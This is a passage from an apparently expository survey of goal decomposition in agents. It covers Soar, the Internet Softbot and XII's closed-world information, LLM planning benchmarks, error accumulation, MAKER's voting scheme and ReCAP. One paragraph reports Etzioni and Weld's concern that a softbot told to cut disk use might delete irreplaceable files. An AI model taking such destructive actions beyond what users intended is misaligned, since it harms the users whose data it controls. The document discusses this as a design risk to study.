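Soar responds to every impasse by creating a *substate* whose goal is to resolve it. The substate contains a description of the problem and a link to the state above it, the *superstate*. The agent selects and applies operators in the substate as usual. After a tie, it might simulate each option and compare the outcomes. After an operator no-change, it can split the operator into parts. Laird gives the example of a robot that selects the operator "fetch" but has no rule for doing it directly. Other rules match this impasse and propose smaller operators, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Some of these lead to further substates, until the robot reaches basic movements.

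Anything the substate adds to a higher state, such as a new preference or a motor command, is a *result*. Once a higher state can make a new decision, the impasse is over, and Soar deletes the substate and everything in it except the results. This can happen before the agent finishes the subtask. In the manual's example, an agent is considering whether to move block A when a child throws the block out of a window. The question no longer matters, so Soar removes the substate and any substates below it.

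Soar's program controls both when a subgoal starts and when it ends. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes operator selection in Soar as leading either to normal application or to a substate created by an impasse. A language model agent that keeps its goal tree as text has no such mechanism, so the model has to detect from its context that it is stuck or that a subtask has become pointless.

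### How chunking turns a solved subgoal into a rule

Soar can also learn from a substate through a process called *chunking*. When the substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the superstate facts those rules used. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Soar replaces specific objects with variables so that the rule can apply in similar situations.

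Suppose a robot has to get to the kitchen and cannot decide between two doors. In the substate, it simulates both moves and finds that the left door leads to the kitchen, so it creates a preference for that door. The reasoning used two facts from the superstate, namely that the kitchen was the destination and that the left door led there. Chunking turns this reasoning into a general rule: if the destination is room x and door y leads to x, prefer y. The next time the robot faces a choice like this, the rule applies immediately and no impasse arises.

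In this way, a subtask that once required several levels of subgoals can become a primitive step, so Soar's goal trees get shallower with practice on familiar tasks. A shallow tree may reflect either experience or a lack of ability, which makes tree depth a poor measure of what an agent can do.

Laird notes that chunking requires deterministic decisions in the substate, so Soar does not use it when a decision depends on numeric preferences. The current version is designed to produce rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, so a mistaken belief about where a door leads could still end up in a rule. If an outside event makes an impasse irrelevant, as when the child throws the block away, Soar learns nothing from the impasse.

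### When a lack of knowledge makes the goal tree grow

A substate can also reach an impasse, which leads to another substate. *NL2GenSym* (2025) notes that this nesting can in theory continue indefinitely and describes it as a strength because it allows richer reasoning. But nesting can also result from missing knowledge. If an agent has no rule that responds to an impasse, nothing proposes an operator in the new substate, so that substate reaches an impasse too. Soar then creates another substate, where the same thing happens, and the stack of goals grows without the agent splitting the problem into anything simpler.

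Laird describes one solution, in which an agent monitors how much time it has spent in a substate and makes a rough or even random choice if time is short. But an engineer has to supply rules for this as well. The architecture runs until a rule halts it or the user interrupts it.

### What an agent must know in order to act

GPS and the block-stacking planners started with all the facts they needed. In the early 1980s, Robert Moore, a researcher at SRI International, examined what changes when an agent lacks some of them. In his best-known example, an agent knows that dialling the right combination opens a safe but cannot open it because it does not know the combination.

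Most people standing in front of a safe know that it has a combination, but to open it they have to know which number the combination is. The order of the logical symbols shows the difference. If K means "the agent knows that" and ∃c means "there is some c such that", the first kind of knowledge is K(∃c: c is the combination) and the second is ∃c: K(c is the combination). The second is a *knowledge precondition* for opening the safe.

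An agent can plan to satisfy a knowledge precondition before it has the missing information. If the combination is on a slip of paper, the agent only has to know that it can learn the numbers by reading the slip. It can then put "read the slip" before "dial the combination" and fill in the numbers later. The rainfall agent did much the same when it searched for the file's extension before it knew which program it would need.

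### The softbot

Knowledge preconditions became a practical matter in the Internet Softbot ("software robot"), which Etzioni and Weld (1994) describe in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*. The softbot, developed at the University of Washington, carried out users' requests with Unix commands and the internet services of the time. Engineers described the preconditions and effects of each service, and a planner combined the services into plans.

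One of these services, netfind, looked up e-mail addresses, given a person's name and either their city or their institution. To find the address of the computer scientist David McAllester, the softbot might therefore search bibliographic databases for one of his technical reports, get his institution from it, and pass that to netfind. The user didn't have to ask for the bibliographic search, because the softbot derived it from a precondition in the description of netfind.

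The softbot could also ask the user questions, but Etzioni and Weld wanted it to avoid unnecessary ones. Suppose a user wants to send a memo to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). The softbot can list every Mitchell there with a single command, so it does that first and asks the user only if it finds more than one. If the user leaves out the university, the softbot would have to search the whole internet for Mitchells. It estimates beforehand how much work its search plan would take, and asks for more details if the estimate is high. Researchers have since run experiments on how an agent should weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it.

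Etzioni and Weld also saw that a planner could reach a goal in a way the user would not want. A softbot asked to bring disk use below 90% might delete irreplaceable files. The planner would treat this plan as correct because it achieves the stated goal. They proposed that a softbot should refuse to make destructive changes and should restore things as far as possible afterwards, but they had not yet implemented these ideas.

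### Why redundant sensing can cost without limit

XII, the planner behind the softbot, had to plan with incomplete information, which GPS never had to do. Classical planners treat any fact missing from their records as false, which is called the *closed-world assumption*. An agent on the internet may be missing a fact only because it has not looked it up, so XII treats missing facts as unknown and can plan *sensing actions* to find out whether they are true.

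Sensing actions have preconditions too. The Unix command `ls` lists the files in a directory. In XII, its preconditions are that a particular command program is running and that the agent is in the right directory, has permission to read it, and knows its path. Each of these can become a subgoal and may require further sensing. Because satisfying the preconditions can involve any amount of planning, Golden and colleagues call the overhead of redundant sensing "potentially unbounded and quite large in practice".

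The waste multiplies because a planner can often satisfy each precondition in several ways. If a plan for looking up one fact has five successive preconditions, and the planner can satisfy each in three ways, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to look up the same fact. If one of them doesn't lead to the goal, the planner may try the others, even if the first lookup already returned all the available information.

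Golden and colleagues illustrate this with a request for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. Suppose the softbot contacts the airline and finds no such fare. Unless it knows the airline's list is complete, it will go on to travel agents. Because some agents appear in several directories or have several phone numbers, it may contact the same agent repeatedly about a flight that does not exist.

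### Local closed-world information

XII avoids this by recording where its knowledge is complete. Besides its database of facts, it has a second database of statements of the form LCW(Φ), where LCW stands for *local closed-world information*. LCW(Φ) means that every true instance of Φ is already among the agent's facts. For example, after running `ls -a` in the directory /tex, XII records the files it found and adds LCW(f is in /tex) to mark the list as complete.

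To decide whether a statement is true, XII first looks for it among its facts. A statement that is absent is false if an LCW statement covers it and unknown otherwise. LCW statements also save memory, since XII does not have to store a separate fact for every file that is *not* in the directory. Storing them all would be impossible because there are infinitely many possible file names.

XII uses these statements to drop sensing actions that could give it no new information. It checks for them when it looks for ways to achieve a goal, as it fills in the details of the plan, and just before it runs a sensing action. An early check saves more work than a later one because XII avoids planning for the preconditions of an unnecessary action.

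Complete knowledge can also justify new subgoals. If the goal is to print every file in a directory, XII first sets a subgoal of getting a complete list of the files. It runs `ls -a`, then creates one printing subgoal for each file. It could not create these subgoals at the start because it did not yet know which files the directory contained.

An action can make complete knowledge incomplete. If XII has recorded the length of every file in a directory and then moves in a file of unknown length, one length is missing. It can then add another subgoal to measure the new file. XII assumes that nothing else changes the world in the meantime, while the softbot relaxed this assumption by giving some of its beliefs an expiry date.

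### The experiment with XII

Golden and colleagues gave the softbot two sets of Unix tasks, such as moving files or finding a file that had more than 5,000 words and contained a certain string. They ran each set with and without local closed-world information and stopped any attempt that reached 100 seconds of computing time.

| Problem set | LCW | Plans examined | Steps executed | Computing time (seconds) | Problems not completed |
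|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable | With | 420 | 55 | 109 | 0 |
| | Without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 | 8 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | With | 373 | 55 | 94 | 0 |
| | Without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 | 1 |

In the first set, the softbot executed about 13 times as many steps without LCW. In a typical file search it ran 16 redundant `ls` commands and 6 redundant commands to find its current directory. Tracking LCW added less than 15% to the computation for each plan the softbot considered.

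The benefit was much smaller in the second set, where every problem had a solution. Golden and colleagues report that the softbot gave up quickly on unachievable goals with LCW, but kept repeating sensing actions without it. So LCW served partly as a stopping rule, since it showed the planner when it had nothing left to find out. The figures probably understate the difference, because the time limit cut off eight of the searches in the first set.

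The test had only 36 problems in a single domain, and Golden and colleagues call for much more experimentation. The method also depends on commands whose output is known to be complete. A file listing meets this requirement but an ordinary web search does not, so a modern agent whose search finds nothing usually cannot conclude that the information does not exist.

### Soar agents that ask a person or a language model

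The Soar manual lists "asking an outside agent for advice" as one way to resolve an impasse. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) builds on this idea with a Soar agent that learns from a person's instructions. If the agent cannot apply an operator directly, it reaches an impasse and has to carry out the operator by choosing smaller ones in a subgoal. Instructions can specify which smaller operator to select at each point. Chunking turns the result into rules, so the person does not have to repeat the instructions.

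A language model can provide some of this advice without taking up a person's time. In a 2023 paper, James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and John Laird studied how an agent can use its own analysis to improve the knowledge it extracts from a language model for robot tasks. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a related design in which a Soar agent controls a robot, talks to the user and queries a language model. The agent checks the model's answers against its information about the current situation before relying on them.

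In this division of labour, the agent checks the language model's suggestions. A language model might suggest putting a cup in a cupboard that the kitchen does not have, and an agent with a record of the room could reject the suggestion. But the agent can catch only errors that conflict with what it knows, and it asks the language model because its own knowledge is incomplete. The 2025 paper reports that its project had so far done little to integrate the language model with this agent, so it is evidence for the design but not for how well the checks work.

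### How far hand-written operators set the limit

In all of these systems, engineers determined which kinds of subgoal were possible. The Soar manual states that the architecture cannot solve any problem until someone adds procedural knowledge. Chunking adds rules, but those rules depend on the knowledge the agent used in its substates. The softbot could combine services in ways nobody had planned, but an engineer had to write a logical description of each new service and rules to guide the search. None of these systems could have read the rainfall agent's error message about an unfamiliar library and worked out what to do unless an engineer had already provided operators for that kind of problem.

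The XII experiment shows that this was not the only limit. The softbot had the same operators in both conditions, but without LCW it failed to complete 9 of the 36 problems. A record of what the agent already knew was enough to complete them without better operators. Even a small set of operators can produce a large goal tree. Two hand-written methods can generate infinitely many task networks, and Soar can build up a stack of substates with no relevant operators.

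Language models weaken the first limit, because they can propose actions that no engineer described. In *NL2GenSym*, a language model writes Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language, and the system tests the rules by running them. Testing is necessary because these rules lack a guarantee that the older planners had. Etzioni and Weld could promise that any plan their planner produced would achieve its goal if certain explicit assumptions held, including that the actions were described accurately. A rule from a language model may work in the test and fail in a situation the test did not cover.

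## Experiments that test planning and execution separately

When an agent fails at a long task, the result alone rarely shows whether it chose the wrong steps or made a mistake in carrying out the right ones. To test planning by itself, researchers give a language model a complete description of the available actions and ask for a sequence that reaches the goal. To test execution, they supply the sequence too and count how many steps the model gets right.

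### The argument for an outside verifier

Language models did badly in the first planning tests. In 2023, GPT-4 produced correct plans for an average of about 12% of tasks across a set of standard planning domains. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues concluded that language models cannot plan. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (2025) summarises their argument that extra training may raise a model's score, but does so by turning planning into approximate retrieval from memory.

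They proposed using language models inside a larger system called LLM-Modulo. Slides from a 2024 tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, use the slogan "LLMs can't plan but can help you in planning". The model generates a candidate plan and an outside verifier checks it. If the plan fails, the verifier sends the errors it found back to the model as a new prompt. In the rainfall example, a verifier would reject a plan that ran the converter before installing the library, and would report the missing precondition.

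This position claims that models only retrieve plans from memory and that their plans are not guaranteed to work. If the first claim is right, models should fail on large tasks they have never seen. But even if a model usually succeeds, its next plan could still fail, so the verifier would still be necessary despite a high score.

### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested the claim about ability. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The tasks were also much larger than those in most earlier tests. Tasks in a widely used block-stacking set have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can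 take more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received a formal description of the actions and the task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The validation program VAL then checked the plan. Three classical planners worked on the same tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. The researchers also ran every task with all names replaced by random strings, so that the model could not use the meanings of words like "drive" or "truck" as hints.

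| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

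With normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu. This lead depends on the choice of domains. Gemini did better in four domains and worse in the other four, and without Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, Scorpion Maidu would have led by 211 tasks to 201. The planners also use far less computation, since they run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds. Still, a model that could only retrieve plans would not come close to these scores on new tasks of this size.

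Gemini's written reasoning gives some idea of how it plans. In the block-stacking tasks, it often puts every block on the table first and then builds the required towers. These two stages, which the model chose itself, make some plans longer than necessary, which the test allowed, but they avoid the problem in Sussman's example, where a planner keeps undoing subgoals it has already achieved. The test covers only this part of self-directed decomposition, because the description listed every action and relevant fact, so the models had no knowledge gaps to fill and no unexpected results to handle.

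### How much the names matter

Random names do not affect the classical planners, but every language model that had solved any tasks with the original names solved fewer with random ones. GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none. Models that could still solve some tasks solved between 6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 41% (DeepSeek-R1) fewer. Gemini wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words).

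A model might recognise a familiar puzzle even under random names. Gemini's reasoning shows that it consistently did so in four domains, for example by identifying a grid with movable boxes as the game Sokoban, and never did so in the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks overall in each group of domains. If its success depended on recalling known puzzles, the drop should have been far larger in the domains it did not recognise.

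Other researchers are more sceptical. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes language models' planning ability as contested. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed, in stages, the predicates (the terms for properties and relations, such as "on" or "clear") in block-stacking tasks. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40% when all were replaced. The model never refused to answer, so all the additional failures came from malformed actions or actions that could not run.

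This is good evidence that wording affects planning even when the problem stays the same, but weaker evidence about what the best models can do. The tasks Debnath and colleagues used have solutions of at most 12 steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped far less on a set that included much longer tasks, even with every name replaced. The finding matters for agents because unfamiliar software often uses unfamiliar terms. An agent might plan well with commands named "install" and "convert" but less well with commands that have arbitrary names.

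### What remains of the verifier view

These results do not contradict the claim about guarantees. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL to identify the failures. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, whereas a language model may return one that looks complete but does not work.

More recent work gives the verifier an even larger role. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) had a coding agent write *heuristics*, programs that guide a search for the shortest plan by estimating how many actions remain until the goal. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than those in the comparison with planners. If a heuristic's estimate is never too high, the standard search algorithm A* returns a shortest plan whenever a plan exists. The agent therefore had to prove that its estimate was never too high in Lean, a programming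 language with a built-in proof checker.

In one domain, a lift carries passengers to their floors. The agent's heuristic is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of waiting passengers, R is the number already in the lift, and F is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Each waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while each passenger in the lift needs only one. Each movement of the lift reaches at most one of the required floors. The sum therefore never exceeds the number of remaining actions.

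The agent decided when it could no longer improve a heuristic, and a separate program checked whether the result was good enough. The program rebuilt the proofs, rejected any that skipped a step or added an assumption, and compared the planner's performance on training tasks with that of Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans. The agent produced an accepted heuristic for each of the 13 domains. The finished system solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion solved 272.

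These scores show that GPT-5.6 Sol can write good guidance for a search program, but not how well it plans without one. The guarantee comes from Lean, a trusted outside verifier. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes the same reliance on such a verifier in other work on programs written by language models. Such a verifier needs an exact description of the task. The rainfall agent gets an error message if the converter fails, but it has no program that can prove in advance that searching for a converter is the right subgoal.

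### How small errors add up

Even a good plan can fail if the agent makes a mistake in one of its steps. As with recursive calls, the risk grows with every step. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, it would need a success rate of 0.5^(1/1000), or about 99.93%, on each step.

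Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to find the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5. An agent with 99% accuracy per step then reaches about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy reaches about 693. The second agent can handle tasks ten times as long, but it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps. This mismatch is the "illusion" in the title. Measurements of time horizons, which express task length as human working time, often use the same 50% threshold.

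In the planning tests, GPT-5 solved a lift task with a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Under the formula, a model with 99% accuracy at each step would produce a valid plan of that length about once in 35 million attempts, so GPT-5 must have been far more accurate than that or have corrected mistakes in its reasoning before it answered.

### Execution when the plan is given

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, the total should be 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair". The sequence of words serves as the plan, and the list contains all the knowledge the model needs.

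The researchers tested seven models from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All except the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first word. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, and the model's accuracy on its first turn was well above that. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

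The accuracy of individual turns fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried over from earlier turns do not fully explain the decline.

### How past errors lead to new ones

Both a longer context and mistakes in that context can make a model less reliable. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Context length stayed about the same, so differences in accuracy between versions had to come from the errors.

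Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. This drop was almost absent in very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. But accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, even in the very large models. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

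Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards task success, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Earlier answers may also have influenced them less because the system removes their earlier reasoning from the context, and they rarely referred back to those answers. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

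Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words at once without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words at a success rate of at least 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. The models date from 2025, and the researchers say further training could change these findings.

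They also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed runs on more realistic tasks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (the household game from the ReAct experiments). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are much less reliable than the controlled experiment, because people often disagree about which step in such a run was the mistake.

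### When errors are not independent

Self-conditioning makes long tasks harder than pⁿ predicts, but other departures from independence make them easier. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks, which are familiar, and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%. If each task has 100 steps, it completes all of the familiar tasks and about 13% of the others, or 57% overall. The formula with p = 0.99 predicts only 37%, because it assumes mistakes are equally likely on every task.

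The agent also has a chance to repair many of its mistakes. If the rainfall agent installs the wrong version of a library, the converter fails and the agent can install another version. Let d be the probability that the agent notices and repairs a mistake before it does any damage. The chance of a lasting error at each step is then (1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.99 and d = 0.9, this is 0.1%, so the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

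Checking can also introduce errors. If the same agent changes 0.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, its chance of getting all 100 steps right falls back to about 74%. Sinha and colleagues found some support for this when they told models to recheck their previous total in every turn. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

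Deleting old turns from the context worked better. Models that saw only the most recent turns kept going for longer, because fewer of their own mistakes remained in the context. This is safe when the model only needs to remember the current total. An agent with several unfinished subtasks can't discard its history so freely, because it still has to return to their parent tasks.

### A million steps without an error

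Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and gave each step a fresh context. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, a single model writing out the whole solution often succeeded with up to five or six disks, but the success rate dropped to zero as more were added.

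MAKER calls a language model separately for every move. The call contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call, counting identical answers as votes, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It then accepts that answer and passes the new position to the call for the next move.

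The effect of this rule is easy to calculate if there are only two possible answers. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every vote. The result is an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence contains k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, which gives the probability that the vote picks the right answer:

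1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99% of the time, its odds are 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises the odds to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. The chance of getting through a task of n steps is the probability above to the power n. For a million steps, it looks like this:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at each step | Chance of a million correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
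| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead k from 3 votes to 4 adds only about one call per step. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about 99, so the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting is much less efficient when each call covers many steps. If one call covered 1,000 steps with 99% accuracy on each step, only about one answer in 23,000 would be completely right, and MAKER would have to collect a huge number of answers before several correct ones agreed. This is why Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves.

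The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training for reasoning, and required an answer to lead by three votes. That lead was enough because the model's error rate on ordinary answers was closer to one in a thousand than one in a hundred. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

### Why MAKER discards suspect answers

Voting assumes that a mistake in one answer does not make the same mistake more likely in the next. If the model gets one move right only 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct decision to about 23%. A single move like this could ruin the whole run, even if the model's average accuracy were very high.

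MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy, but it reduced the number of moves with several wrong votes. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often when the program accepted long answers and tried to repair bad formatting.

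Discarding did not remove every difficult case. One move took 18 votes because the model repeatedly misidentified the top disk on a peg as disk 14 instead of disk 2. The right answer eventually won, but the researchers see this case as a reason to find better ways to keep errors independent, such as rewording the question between votes.

Voting helped much less in the running-total experiment, where Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote among several answers from a Gemma3 model at each turn. This may be because all the answers in a vote were generated from the same context, including the same earlier mistakes, whereas each call in MAKER receives only the latest position.

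### Who split the task

The researchers supplied the decomposition. They made each subtask a single move, chose what information each call should pass on, and gave the model a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve that disk. The model never had to work out how moving one disk would help to move the whole stack.

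Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test execution separately from what they call insight, the ability to come up with ideas and plans. They also report that models usually suggest the same strategy when the prompt does not include one. GPT-4.1 mini might therefore have managed without being given the strategy, but the million-step run did not test this.

MAKER is strong evidence that an agent can reliably follow a very long list of small steps, but it does not show whether an agent can write such a list for an unfamiliar task. Its goal tree has more than a million subtasks but only one level below the original task, and the researchers knew the number of moves in advance. No subtask could reveal a new problem and lead to further subtasks, as the converter did in the rainfall example.

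Voting on subgoals would also be harder than voting on moves. Two calls that choose the same move give identical answers, but two agents may describe the same subgoal in different words or propose different subgoals that would both work. They may also agree on a poor subgoal because it sounds plausible. A vote measures only agreement, so it does not replace a verifier that checks whether the subgoal helps.

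The same researchers ran a small test in which the agents did split the task themselves. One agent divided a multiplication problem into two simpler problems and described how to combine the answers. Other agents voted on the proposed splits, and the system then split each part the same way until it could go no further or reached a depth limit of five. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers tested and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. A single call to the same model did worse on both.

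This is a first sign that voting can work on splits that no person wrote. But there are well-known ways to break multiplication into parts, and the researchers had already set every split to produce two subtasks. They also kept the depth limit fixed while varying the number of votes, so the improvement is evidence for more voting, not for deeper splitting.

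## Experiments on how far language models should split a task

In MAKER's million-step run, people chose the subtasks. A model that chooses its own also has to decide whether a task needs splitting and when the parts are small enough. Every split adds model calls, and information can get lost each time work passes between a task and its subtasks. Researchers have tried several rules for these decisions, and some have trained models to make them.

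### Splitting only after a failure

One rule is to split a task only when the agent cannot do it in one piece. The rule comes from ADaPT ("as-needed decomposition and planning"), which Archiki Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model first attempts the whole task. If it fails, a planner splits the task into subtasks, and each subtask goes through the same procedure. Likewise, the rainfall agent split the task of opening the file only after the command had failed.

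As in Soar, the goal tree grows only where the agent gets stuck, so a more capable model produces a shallower tree for the same task. But every failed attempt takes time and compute, and may leave half-finished changes behind. The agent also has to notice the failure. If a file opens normally but uses unexpected units, the agent has no reason to split the step.

### How ReCAP plans ahead and revises

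Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, describe a method that plans before it acts. It works like this:

1. The model writes a short thought and a complete, ordered list of subtasks.
2. The agent attempts only the first subtask. If the subtask is primitive, the harness executes it and adds the result to the context. Otherwise the whole procedure starts again, with this subtask as the task.
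3. The harness puts the parent task's latest thought and remaining subtasks back into the context, and the model revises the list.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

On the rainfall task, a run could look like this:

| Current task | List of subtasks | Result of the first subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Chart the rainfall | Get the records; add up each year; draw the chart | Not a single command, so the agent splits it |
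| Get the records | Download the file; open it as a table | Succeeds |
| Get the records | Open it as a table | Fails |
| Get the records | Identify the format; convert the file; open the table | Succeeds |
| Get the records | Convert the file; open the table | Not a single command, so the agent splits it |
| Convert the file | Get the converter; run it | Succeeds |
| Convert the file | Run the converter | Fails because a library is missing |
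| Convert the file | Install the older library; run the converter | Succeeds, and so does the next subtask |
| Get the records | Open the table | Succeeds |
| Chart the rainfall | Add up each year; draw the chart | The agent continues with its original plan |

When the file fails to open, the agent has nothing left on its list for "get the records". Under ReCAP's prompt, the model must then judge whether the task is complete and, if not, generate the necessary subtasks. The model therefore decides when a branch ends, and it could in principle keep adding subtasks. The prompt also includes an instruction about scope, "Do not generate subtasks beyond the current task."

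The model's context usually holds only the last 64 exchanges, so the original plan could drop out during a long detour. To prevent this, the harness stores the current list for every unfinished task between the original assignment and the present subtask, and puts each list back in the context when the agent returns to that task. The rainfall agent would get "draw the chart" back even after hundreds of steps on the converter.

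### What ReCAP achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared ReCAP with ReAct, which has no separate plan, and with their own version of ADaPT. All the agents in this table ran on GPT-4o and had one attempt per task:

| Test | Actions per task | ReCAP | ADaPT | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cooking, every action immediate | 10–57 | 70% | 40% | 38% |
| Simulated cooking with waiting times | 21–82 | 53% | 14% | 24% |
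| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 4–25 | 91% | – | 84% |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 1–10 | 63.5% | – | 63.5% |

ReCAP's advantage was largest on long tasks and disappeared on the shortest. In a typical case, a lettuce was on the cutting board that the agent needed for an onion. ReAct often kept putting the onion on top of the lettuce and taking it off again. ReCAP went back to the parent task, revised its list and moved the lettuce first. Zhang and colleagues report that ReCAP never got into an infinite loop on the harder recipes, but every run had a step limit, so they could not see what would have happened without one.

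ReCAP cost about $118 to run on the 134 household tasks, compared with $38 for ReAct. ReAct did not get the same budget for extra reasoning, so some of ReCAP's gain may come from more computation rather than better splitting. ADaPT's low scores are weak evidence against splitting a task only after an attempt fails, because ADaPT's designers had not written a version for the cooking tasks and might have set it up differently.

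The researchers also limited the number of levels on one recipe, a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato. ReCAP succeeded in 80% of runs with no limit, 70% with five levels, 60% with four, 10% with three and none with two. Under a tight limit, the model had to choose actions while its subtasks were still too large. In a separate analysis of this recipe, the trees had an average depth of 3.4. Allowing more levels helped until the agent could break the task into single kitchen actions, but the test covers only one recipe and does not show that even deeper trees would help.

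### Recursive language models

A *recursive language model* calls copies of itself to work on parts of a problem. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed the method in 2025 for texts too long for a model to handle well. The harness stores the text as a variable in an interactive Python session instead of putting it into the context window. The model writes code to inspect the text, cut it into pieces and send each piece, with a question, to a copy of itself. It then combines the answers.

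The original experiments used a recursion depth of 1, so the copies were ordinary language models that could not make further calls. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work and added depth 2, where each copy gets its own Python session and can call more copies. In one test, the model must find a phrase hidden in irrelevant text. In the other, OOLONG, it must classify and count almost every entry in a long list to answer questions.

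| Test and model | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrase, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Hidden phrase, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
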